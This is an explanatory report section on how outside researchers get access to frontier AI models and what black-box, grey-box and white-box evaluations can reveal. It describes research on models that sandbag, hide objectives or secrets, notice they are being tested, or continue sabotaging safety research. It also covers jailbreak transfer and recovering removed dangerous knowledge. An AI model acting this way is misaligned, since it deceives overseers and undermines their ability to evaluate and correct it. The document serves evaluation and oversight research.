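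According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), the company expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need such a model, and many of them lobbied for a place for two months. Those already admitted could also lose access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that after the US export order of June, Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept their preview access while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its own.

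In October 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with something closer to a published rulebook. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access to models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what each requires:

- Defense Access is open to individuals, including independent researchers. They show a passport or similar document, possibly take a live selfie, and describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
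- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and covers up to 75 users. Applicants need background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of competence. A small firm, for instance, must have existed for a year and employ at least two certified testers. The target is two weeks, though high demand has stretched it.
- Specialized Access is for tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It covers up to 25 users, Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government, and there is no target date. Glasswing's members moved to this tier.

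An independent researcher with a passport may now get access in two days, at least for defensive work. Some large companies spent the spring lobbying for the same access. But the list of permitted uses covers only security work done with the model, not research on the model itself, and Anthropic's usage policy applies in full at every tier.

### Why early customers' praise is weak evidence

Launch announcements often quote early customers, nearly always favorably. *Generation Text*, a newsletter article, described GPT-3's first users in 2020 as "raving" about its memos, blog posts and computer code. The Glasswing announcement likewise included partners' findings from several weeks with Mythos Preview.

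Enthusiastic customer comments are weak evidence that a model is well liked when the company chooses which ones to print. In an invented example, 50 customers try a model and the announcement prints ten enthusiastic comments. If each customer had an 80% chance of liking the model, the company would almost certainly find ten who did. If the chance were only 30%, it would still find ten 96% of the time. The ten comments are therefore almost equally likely in both cases. By contrast, if ten customers picked at random were all enthusiastic, that result would be about 18,000 times as likely at 80% as at 30%.

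The developer has usually chosen both the customers and which of their comments to publish, and the customers have interests of their own. Three of Glasswing's launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, offer Mythos Preview through their cloud services. Partners were using free credits and needed Anthropic's goodwill to keep their access. They had also signed agreements to keep their findings confidential, and Anthropic loosened these only in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

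Selective reporting does much less to weaken a claim that something happened at least once. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that the maintainers had since fixed it. One such case is enough to show that the model can find old, serious flaws, no matter how many failures Anthropic left out. Selected cases cannot show that a model is reliable or harmless, because those claims also depend on the unpublished cases.

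### A hundred places for 10,000 applicants

An example with invented figures shows how much the choice of testers can matter. A developer has 100 places and 10,000 applicants. The applicants include 500 specialists in ethnic bias, which is on the developer's priority list, and another 300 people who speak Yoruba, which nobody at the developer has thought about. The model has two flaws. One is a subtle ethnic bias that each specialist has a 10% chance of finding. The other is dangerous first-aid advice in Yoruba, which any speaker would notice on the first day.

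If the developer gives all 100 places to the applicants who best fit its priorities, the specialists will almost certainly find the bias (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ is over 99.99%), but nobody will find the first-aid problem, assuming no specialist speaks Yoruba. A lottery would admit about five specialists, who would have roughly a 40% chance of finding the bias, but it would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of admitting at least one Yoruba speaker.

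Each additional place given to the same subject adds less. The first 30 specialists already have a 96% chance of finding the bias. Filling the other 70 places by lottery would keep that chance at 96% and add an 88% chance of finding the first-aid problem. On these numbers, a mixture is clearly better than using only specialists or only a lottery.

Flaws like the Yoruba one have occurred in practice. Longpre and colleagues list weaknesses involving languages with little training text among the problems outsiders found in models after release. OpenAI's areas of interest now include performance in such languages.

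The example favours lotteries, however, because anyone who spoke the language could spot the flaw. If only three of the 10,000 applicants know enough virology to recognise a dangerous answer, a lottery admits at least one of them about 3% of the time, while a developer that reads the applications could admit all three. Vetting also keeps out people with bad intentions. If ten of the applicants were criminals, a lottery would admit at least one of them about 10% of the time. In 2020 OpenAI could tolerate a spammer among GPT-3's testers because it could close the account. A criminal with a few days' use of a model that finds flaws in every major operating system is a much more serious risk, and so is an honest laboratory that lets someone steal its password.

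These are good arguments for checking identity, skill and security, but they don't support choosing among the people who pass by how well their questions match the developer's. A developer could check everyone and then draw lots, or let someone else choose the topics. The best defence of choosing by fit is that staff have to read the reports and fix the flaws, and they will act faster on a topic they are already working on. That seems a fair reason to reserve some of the places for applicants whose questions fit, but not all of them, since the developer's own testers cover its priorities anyway.

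### What people without access study instead

Most people who study language models aren't in any early-access programme. They work on a model they can get, wait for the release, or rely on what the developer publishes.

Bucknall and Trager measured how common the first of these was. They sorted 66 AI safety papers, collected in April 2023, by how the researchers accessed the models they studied. Company researchers used their own organisation's model in 26 of 37 papers. Academics used openly available models in ten of 18 papers and an API in five. The sample started from the publications of five AI organisations and added papers that cited them, so it probably overstates industry's share of the field, but the difference between the two groups is too large for that to explain.

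They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all with academic posts, said access strongly affected which projects they took on, and one spoke of "entire projects" that a laboratory had passed over. Open models didn't always help. One interviewee wanted to study how models keep track of variables, as when a user says *x* will stand for one word and *y* for another. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models of the time struggled, so they gave the interviewee little to investigate. Seven of the 12 brought up abilities that appear only in larger models.

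Bucknall and Trager concluded that developers should build a research API. It would offer clear information about each model, the probabilities behind its outputs, continued access to old versions, fine-tuning, and families of models that differ in one respect, such as size. GPT-2, released in four sizes, was one such family.

Substitutes also arrive late. GPT-3 had no openly available match until Meta released OPT-175B, a model of similar size that researchers could run on their own machines, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft invites access to Azure OpenAI Service, GPT-3*. That was in May 2022, almost two years after OpenAI described GPT-3 and six months after it dropped the waitlist, so people who had waited for GPT-3 itself got it sooner. The gap may be shorter now. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without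 safeguards, though it didn't say how many would publish the weights.

A few people borrow access from someone who has it. In 2023 a post titled *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access* invited AI safety researchers and creative writers to apply to use code-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 base model, through an intermediary. A base model has been trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant, so it helps researchers work out which stage of training produces which behaviour. The public could use other base models, including OpenAI's davinci-002, but not this one. The arrangement gave access to creative writers, a group that none of the official programmes mentions. It also meant that a private intermediary decided who could use the model, and the developer could no longer tell who was sending the requests. The risk was small with a model as limited as GPT-3.5, but sharing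 a model like Mythos informally would defeat the purpose of vetting.

Researchers who wait for general availability can test the product people use, choose their own questions and publish without permission, but they find problems only after the public has encountered them. Outside researchers can also read the system card for free and can find inconsistencies or missing tests in it, but they can't rerun the experiments. Longpre and colleagues called companies' reports on their internal testing "largely irreproducible".

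### When a finding on a substitute carries over

An outsider's finding about an older or open model may also hold for the frontier model, depending on the kind of finding.

Tests of a weaker model are better evidence of what a stronger model can do than of what it can't. If the weaker model can write convincing fake news, the stronger one almost certainly can too, unless its developer has trained it not to. But the weaker model's failure to find serious flaws in software is very little evidence that the stronger one would also fail. In early April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, which did substantially better in Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. An outsider who had carefully tested Opus 4.6 and correctly found the danger modest would have underestimated the danger of Mythos Preview by applying that finding to it.

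Different models often share a type of flaw, even when its measured rate differs between them. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, some containing names and phone numbers. In 2023 a group that included some of the same researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce training text too. ChatGPT had seemed resistant at first because the method that worked on other models failed on it, so the group had to find another. The GPT-2 work had correctly identified a flaw to look for in later models, but anyone who only repeated its test on ChatGPT would have reported that the flaw was gone.

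When outside researchers test open models as substitutes for closed ones, their results about safeguards are the least dependable. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues developed attacks on open models and tried them on closed ones. The attacks worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2, and 2.1% on Claude. Results from the open models were therefore a good guide to the vulnerability of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but greatly exaggerated Claude's. Safeguard classifiers have since made open models worse substitutes, because an open model doesn't come with the closed model developer's classifiers.

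To apply an explanation from a substitute to the frontier model, a researcher needs information about both models. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training on human ratings of its answers, then learned after publication that the model had never had that training. The behaviour was real, but the explanation was wrong, so it gave no reason to expect the same behaviour in other models trained on ratings. The safest use of a substitute is therefore to develop a specific suspicion and a test for it, then run the test on the frontier model as soon as access opens. A null result on the substitute should count as almost no evidence about the frontier model.

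### Account bans and the safe harbour proposal

Even after release, many outsiders hesitate to test the most sensitive behaviour. To see whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, and most developers' usage policies forbid that. The developer can close the researcher's account, which may end their other projects too.

According to Longpre and colleagues, this had already happened to people doing public-interest research on OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney systems. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but they do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced existing works, and the company repeatedly suspended his account. In its terms at the time, Midjourney warned anyone who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're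 going to come find You and collect that money from You".

The legal threat is more speculative. American law allows companies to sue people who use a computer without authorisation or get around technical locks on copyrighted material. Longpre and colleagues point to older cases against security researchers, and to OpenAI's argument in court that *The New York Times* had in effect hacked its model while gathering evidence for a lawsuit. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly. A typical academic was probably much more likely to be banned than sued, but the fear of either affects research. According to the paper, one reason so many people tested Meta's Llama models was that researchers could run them on their own computers, without an account that a company could suspend. Some of the reliance on substitutes therefore comes from the terms of service rather than waitlists.

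The paper proposes that developers voluntarily make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules, and treats such research as authorised under computer-crime law. The researcher in turn reports flaws promptly, leaves other people's data alone and keeps dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers an independent review of research proposals, and reinstates accounts it closed by mistake. The developer must not be the sole judge of good faith, as both Meta and Anthropic were under their own policies in 2024.

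Criminals may call themselves researchers to gain protection. This is easier to handle for legal protection, which depends on what people did. A court can examine that afterwards, and anyone who caused harm or broke the disclosure rules loses the protection. Protecting accounts from being blocked is harder, because a developer's systems have to decide at once, without knowing the user's motives. Longpre and colleagues concede that some researchers may need approval in advance. They suggest that universities or other trusted bodies give it, each with its own traceable API keys and responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data. This arrangement is proxy access with the developer's knowledge, and the developer would no longer choose the subjects. It could still fail if developers accepted only a few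 friendly institutions.

A safe harbour wouldn't help anyone reach an unreleased model. It also relies on judging a researcher's conduct afterwards, which is reasonable when the worst result is a page of hate speech, but much less reasonable when it could be working instructions for a pathogen.

Developers have partly adopted the idea. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, though the wording left its scope somewhat unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by several of the same authors, still found that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection, but this finding relies on the 2024 review, so it doesn't show what changed after that.

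HackerOne (2026), which runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers, grant them limited exemptions from the terms of service, and support them if third parties sue. CyberScoop traces the idea partly to the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop charging good-faith security researchers. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the framework.

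In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public reward programme for safety problems that don't count as security flaws. This gives outsiders a recognised way to report such problems, but OpenAI decides which risks are "meaningful" enough to qualify.

Protection from bans has advanced least. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells researchers who have lost an account to appeal through the help centre, and the programme does not exempt them from the usage policy. Anthropic's researcher programme offers no exemption either, and refers people who study ways around its safeguards to a bug bounty. However, an Anthropic employee can request an exemption for an outsider they already work closely with, and Anthropic then labels the account accordingly. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, but it is available only to researchers who already have a close collaborator at the company.

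## What queries alone can show, and what needs deeper access

Outsiders with access to a frontier model can usually only send it requests and read its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations. Few evaluators can see the probabilities behind an answer, retrain the model or examine its internal computations.

Evaluators who can only query a model can readily show that it does something, but they can't reliably show that it is unable to do something. In experiments so far, deeper access has helped most with finding abilities that a model has but doesn't display, and much less with finding hidden habits and aims.

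### Black-box access

With queries alone, an evaluator can run standard tests, hold long conversations, give the model tools, and search for requests that make it misbehave. Charnock and colleagues also count as black-box some kinds of access that ordinary customers don't get. An evaluator may be able to query earlier checkpoints, read the raw reasoning the model writes before answering, or switch off the safeguard classifiers. Some evaluators get a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, so if it fails to plan a cyberattack, they know that it wasn't refusing. In all these cases, the evaluator still interacts with the model only by sending and reading text.

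Queries alone can prove that a model has a capability. If it writes a working exploit, evaluators don't need to look inside it to know that it can. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box results reflect how the system would behave in practice, and the method works on any model, regardless of its internal design.

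Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A model that gets a biology question wrong may lack the knowledge, need a better prompt, or be withholding the answer. Queries are also poor at finding rare problems, because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A random sample of everyday requests can show that a failure is uncommon in everyday use. But it would almost certainly miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves, because everyday requests don't contain the trigger.

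### Grey-box access

The simplest grey-box extra is a view of next-token probabilities. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question with probability 0.7. An evaluator who sees only the answers has to ask repeatedly and count. After 100 tries, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points, so any estimate between about 61% and 79% would be unsurprising. Cutting the error to one point would take 2,100 tries. An evaluator who can see the probabilities reads 0.7 off a single query.

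Access to token probabilities saves more queries when an answer is rare. If a model gives a specific harmful answer once in a million times, an evaluator needs about three million tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. With full probabilities, they can supply that answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to find how likely it is. But they have to know the exact wording in advance, and the API has to show the probabilities of unlikely tokens as well as the top few.

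Reading the probabilities a model assigns to its answers doesn't remove the error that comes from sampling questions. Suppose a model answers half the questions in a large pool correctly with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. If an evaluator draws 100 questions at random and asks each once, the standard error of the estimated accuracy for the whole pool is 4.6 percentage points. Reading the probabilities reduces it to 2.0 points. Probabilities also help less with reasoning models, whose final answer depends on working that differs from run to run. The probability of the last token shows only what the model would answer after the working in that run, so the evaluator still has to sample many runs.

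Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples is the more powerful addition to query access, because it can bring out knowledge that none of the evaluator's prompts would. Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box, while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the white-box techniques. The label matters because a developer can offer fine-tuning through an API without sharing the model's weights.

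### White-box access

White-box access lets an evaluator examine a model's internal calculations. As the model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The evaluator can record the activations, change them partway through, and compute gradients, which show how a small change to any number in the calculation would affect the output. Gradients can guide the search for failures, so it relies less on trial and error.

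Researchers often interpret activations by training a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect something such as deception from these numbers alone. They also use sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, some of which a person can recognise as a topic or tone.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With queries, the auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering. White-box access also lets them check whether a classifier can tell from the model's activations if the user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't pander to them. That would be stronger evidence than any number of conversations without pandering. But a capable model very likely does represent a user's stated politics, and detecting this doesn't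 show whether the model panders. A negative result isn't conclusive either, because the classifier itself may be poor.

A better reason to examine a model's internals is that the model may notice when it is being tested. Apollo Research lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons tests of a finished model fall short. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test gives the same answers as one that would behave well anyway, but evaluators might be able to distinguish the two by their activations.

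White-box tools can't yet fully explain why a large model behaves as it does. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem. Activations also don't show how the developer trained the model. Learning that requires access to documents and data, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access.

### The argument that queries are too little

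The case that Casper and colleagues make can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. A rigorous audit has to say something about a system's worst behaviour and its causes, as well as collecting examples of failure.
2. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so queries can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out.
3. The result depends on which inputs the auditors thought of. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place.
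4. Looking inside a model, retraining it and learning how the developer built it all produce evidence that queries can't.
5. Technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the risk of leaks close to that of practices companies already accept.

Therefore, rigorous audits need white-box access and information about development, and every audit should disclose what access the auditors had.

The last part of the conclusion is easy to accept, because finding no problems by querying a model means something different from finding none after retraining it. Readers can't weigh either result without knowing which test was used.

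Queries alone can't rule out failures in a large model, but no current white-box method can either. The argument for white-box access therefore depends on whether it finds important things that queries miss in practice. In 2024, much of the evidence came from image classifiers, where gradients are particularly useful. Casper and colleagues conceded that gradients are harder to use on text and that some black-box methods are competitive with white-box ones when used against language models.

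Given that concession, one could argue that a skilled evaluator who can only query a model will still find most of what matters. Bucknall and Trager gave this view some support in 2023, concluding that basic querying was enough for many evaluations of the time, though perhaps not for those of future models. Google went further in 2021. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act, it said there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and Google had an obvious interest in making it.

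Several experiments now bear on the reply. In each, researchers trained a model to hide something and then tried to find it.

### Finding abilities a model doesn't show

Che and colleagues tested whether dangerous knowledge could be recovered from models after training meant to remove it. They applied eight methods of this training, called "unlearning", to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, targeting biology that could help make weapons. They saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65. They then tried five recovery techniques that changed only the input and six that changed the model's activations or weights.

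The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of this biology. The best version from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%, roughly what guessing would give. The strongest input technique raised these scores to between 27% and 39%, while the strongest technique that altered the model raised them to between 36% and 71%. The score for one method, ELM, rose from 24% to 38% with the best input technique and to 71% with the best alteration. An evaluator who had only the input techniques would have reported that ELM removed most of the knowledge, even though altering the model recovered all of it.

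Fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning methods matched or beat the best input technique. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private input technique that most of the team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

Fine-tuning seems to have mostly uncovered knowledge the models already had, since there were few examples and scores stopped rising at about the original level. Some of the examples were biology papers, so fine-tuning might also have taught the models some new material.

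The result's meaning is less clear for a model that stays behind an API. If customers can't fine-tune the model, they can't recover its knowledge this way, and a fine-tuned score overstates what they can get out of it. Che and colleagues treat such scores as a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might achieve. They also tested whether results from altered models help predict the worst behavior that inputs can elicit. Adding those results raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.77 to 0.83 (with four predictors), so the share of variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%. The gain is modest and comes from versions of a single small model.

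*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a kind of password. The other three were honest, though two of them had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

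In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on the activations, but couldn't train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models of sandbagging and cleared Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter sandbagger that the red team had trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter model. The blue team wrote that Cedar was the only one of the five that anyone should deploy.

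In the second phase, with training allowed and another 80 person-hours, the team classified two of the five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5. With training, the team identified Cedar as a sandbagger and became less suspicious of one honest model, but it wrongly reversed its verdict on the other sandbagger, which it had caught in the first phase. The team had run out of time to train that model on the one task where it was underperforming.

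The blue team had the models' weights throughout, so this compares having weights with and without permission to train, rather than black-box with white-box access. The probes had correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger on many tasks, and using them would have led to somewhat better answers, but double negatives also triggered them and the team didn't trust them enough. Queries had mostly worked in a practice round with easier models, so they failed here partly because the red team was trying hard.

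In later analysis, training on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a jump in score doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. This matters to someone investigating deception, but less to someone deciding whether a model is dangerous. That decision depends mostly on what the model can do, so the higher score is the right one to use whether or not the model was sandbagging.

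This evidence is limited because the password method may be easier to undo than underperformance a model develops on its own, and results from one blue team can't establish a success rate.

### Finding hidden aims and habits

In the best-known test of this kind, at Anthropic in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective to do whatever it predicted would score well with the systems that rate models in training, even when users wouldn't want it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective. Those three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

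This is weaker support for deeper access than it appears, because only one team lacked it. The other three had both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which of the two made the difference. The distinction matters because finding a training document that describes the objective is a very different achievement from identifying the objective from the activations.

In a later study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested the tools separately. They trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model, for instance, gave advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. A second AI then used each tool to try to guess the secret. Tools that read the activations beat simple baselines, but the best black-box techniques, which use only queries, did better in all three settings tested.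 Unlike real auditors, the guesser knew what kind of secret to look for.

In a larger and harder test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit to it. An AI investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers gave the investigator one extra tool at a time and ran 16 investigations for each pairing of model and tool.

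With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time. With the three best tools, it succeeded 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% of the time. All three were black-box, and each had another AI write a wide range of prompts for the investigator. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models more strongly trained not to confess.

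One model criticised AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator spotted this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator spot this, but with one black-box tool it did so in 15 of 16 runs.

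These results don't fully support the claim that queries find most of what matters. Even the best tool missed the behaviour in 42% of runs, and on the hardest quarter of the models no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Part of the trouble with white-box tools was that the investigator, a small model, often failed to use good evidence. In one case, a sparse autoencoder turned up features about the format of programming contests. A human expert might have inferred from these that the model was faking solutions to coding tests, but the investigator did not. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work in which comparing activations from before and after fine-tuning let an AI agent infer the subject of the training much better than prompting did. An outsider could make this comparison only with an earlier checkpoint.

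The most successful black-box tools needed controls that a chat window lacks and an API may not offer, such as having the model continue raw text, write the user's side of a conversation, or carry on from an answer that the evaluator has begun. Cywiński and colleagues say that their definition of "black-box" includes such non-standard features. A developer that wants to argue that queries are enough would have to provide those features.

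The two groups of experiments can be reconciled by distinguishing hidden habits from suppressed abilities. A hidden habit by definition shows up in some answers, so enough varied prompts have a fair chance of provoking it. An ability that training has suppressed may not show up in any answer the evaluator sees, but fine-tuning brings it back. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't give their investigator fine-tuning, so their results aren't evidence against its usefulness. On this evidence, the reply to Casper and colleagues is reasonable for habits and wrong for suppressed abilities. The evidence for reading activations is weaker than the evidence for retraining, though it comes from early versions of the tools. Researchers had trained all of these models to hide things, so the experiments don't measure how often a frontier model does so without such training.

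### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access based on the depth of access, the information provided and the time allowed. They interpret these levels as matching the three standards of access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, including to checkpoints and helpful-only versions; raw reasoning; classifiers on or off | Adds output probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, unfiltered fine-tuning and the classifiers' responses | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, and full access to the classifiers |
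| Information | Outline of training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | Adds settings, tool configurations and detailed test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and safety datasets |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

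Even the first level requires more than some evaluators have received, since those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had about a week. Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers today. The experiments suggest that level 2 also provides most of the proven benefit, because it includes fine-tuning. A developer willing to go only one step beyond queries should probably offer level 2.

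Each level combines several kinds of access, and a company can offer some without the others. It could allow fine-tuning for one release and provide more documents for another. But one kind of access doesn't fully replace another. An evaluator who has read everything about a model's training may still be unable to find a backdoor without inspecting the model's internals.

### What could go wrong, and the proposed remedies

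Deeper access can leak a developer's secrets. Outsiders can work out details of a model's architecture from output probabilities alone, and they might be able to reconstruct some of its weights from activations and gradients. Evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another, even without meaning to. A list of the weaknesses an evaluator found in a safeguard classifier would be valuable to criminals.

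An evaluator could also misuse the model, and Charnock and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. That version belongs to level 1, so deeper access isn't always more dangerous. Someone who can query a model that refuses nothing can do more immediate harm than someone who can only study its activations in a locked room. Developers that already let outsiders query helpful-only models can't easily cite misuse as a reason to refuse deeper access, although theft of the weights remains a legitimate worry.

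Most remedies are meant to let evaluators test a model without being able to copy it. The simplest is a research API that runs the evaluator's calculations on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access if it allows any analysis but no copying of the weights. It is hard to decide which results the API should return. A small subset of the weights would probably be harmless, but some innocent-looking combinations of weights and activations could allow someone to reconstruct the model. The developer therefore has to be able to object to particular requests, and Casper and colleagues want a process for settling any disputes. Alternatively, evaluators can develop their tests on a mock model, and the developer then runs the finished tests on the real one. This protects the weights well but makes it hard to investigate unexpected results.

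A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that runs agreed code on data that neither party can read directly, so the evaluator doesn't see the weights and the developer doesn't see the test questions. For now, this requires all parties to be online at the same time. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a result came from a particular calculation without revealing the data behind it. Charnock and colleagues expect that such privacy-preserving tools will have to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large models.

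The alternative is to bring the evaluators to the model. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. On-site evaluators can adjust their investigation when they find something odd, and the weights stay on the company's premises. Companies can also issue accounts that expire, log every file opened, and require confidentiality agreements. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes using "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions, to keep know-how from reaching competitors.

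Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another. That may be true, but the risk from auditors comes on top of the risk from employees.

All these arrangements take time from engineers and security staff, who are often busiest just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, so that each evaluation doesn't begin with a negotiation, and one staff member to coordinate it. These measures would help with scheduling but wouldn't much reduce the engineering work of building a research API, which is probably the larger burden the first time.

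### Has any outsider tried white-box tests on a closed model?

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. Access has since deepened. METR has had employee-like access at Anthropic, and OpenAI plans to have four outside assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work in a secure environment on its premises, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

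Access to a company's systems doesn't necessarily include access to the inside of its models. An employee may be able to read documents and question colleagues without ever recording a model's activations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, whether this shows up in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review by its staff of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. An evaluator could do much of the work in either pilot with transcripts and documents.

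Goodfire is the most likely exception. It builds tools for reading models' internals, including the sparse autoencoders that Sheshadri and colleagues used, and it would be an odd choice for a project that involved only queries. But its presence at OpenAI doesn't show what it is allowed to examine there. As of early December 2026, no outside evaluator appears to have published a white-box test of a closed frontier model. The statement from January may therefore still be true, though it probably won't be for much longer.

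## Whether the model tested is the model people use

Even when evaluators can examine a model in depth, their findings apply to the version they tested, and the public may be using a different one. A single product name can cover several sets of weights, each of which can behave very differently depending on the classifiers and instructions used with it.

### Weights, checkpoints and deployed systems

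A test of the final weights with every safeguard off is the best evidence of what a model can do. It is relevant to anyone worried that the weights will be stolen, that an attack will defeat the safeguards, or that vetted users will misuse a version without safeguards. It doesn't show what an ordinary customer can get from the model.

Training after a checkpoint can add or remove abilities or change the model's behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives results for the final versions unless it states otherwise. One exception is UK AISI's test of whether Mythos 5 would sabotage AI safety research, which used a pre-release checkpoint. When UK AISI began the sabotage on the model's behalf, the checkpoint actively continued it 14% of the time, compared with 1% or 2% for the released versions of three older models. Later training might have raised or lowered that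 14% rate. An evaluator with two checkpoints, as UK AISI had for Mythos Preview, can at least see how much they differ.

Anthropic did much of its dangerous-biology testing on an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5, which had no refusal training. It expected this version and the final model to have similar dangerous abilities, but didn't compare them directly. The helpful-only version still showed some reluctance. An AI grader screened 2,440 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version, and a researcher reviewed the nine that stood out. In six of these, the model considered refusing and then made a proper effort. In two, it reasoned that it shouldn't try too hard at one harmful part of the task. Results from such a version could slightly understate the danger, but they are much better evidence of ability than refusals are.

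The deployed system adds classifiers, any fallback, and a system prompt to the model. The system prompt is the set of instructions a developer puts before every conversation. Mythos 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt in its Claude app. A company that builds a chatbot on the API writes its own system prompt, so good test results for the app are weak evidence about that company's chatbot.

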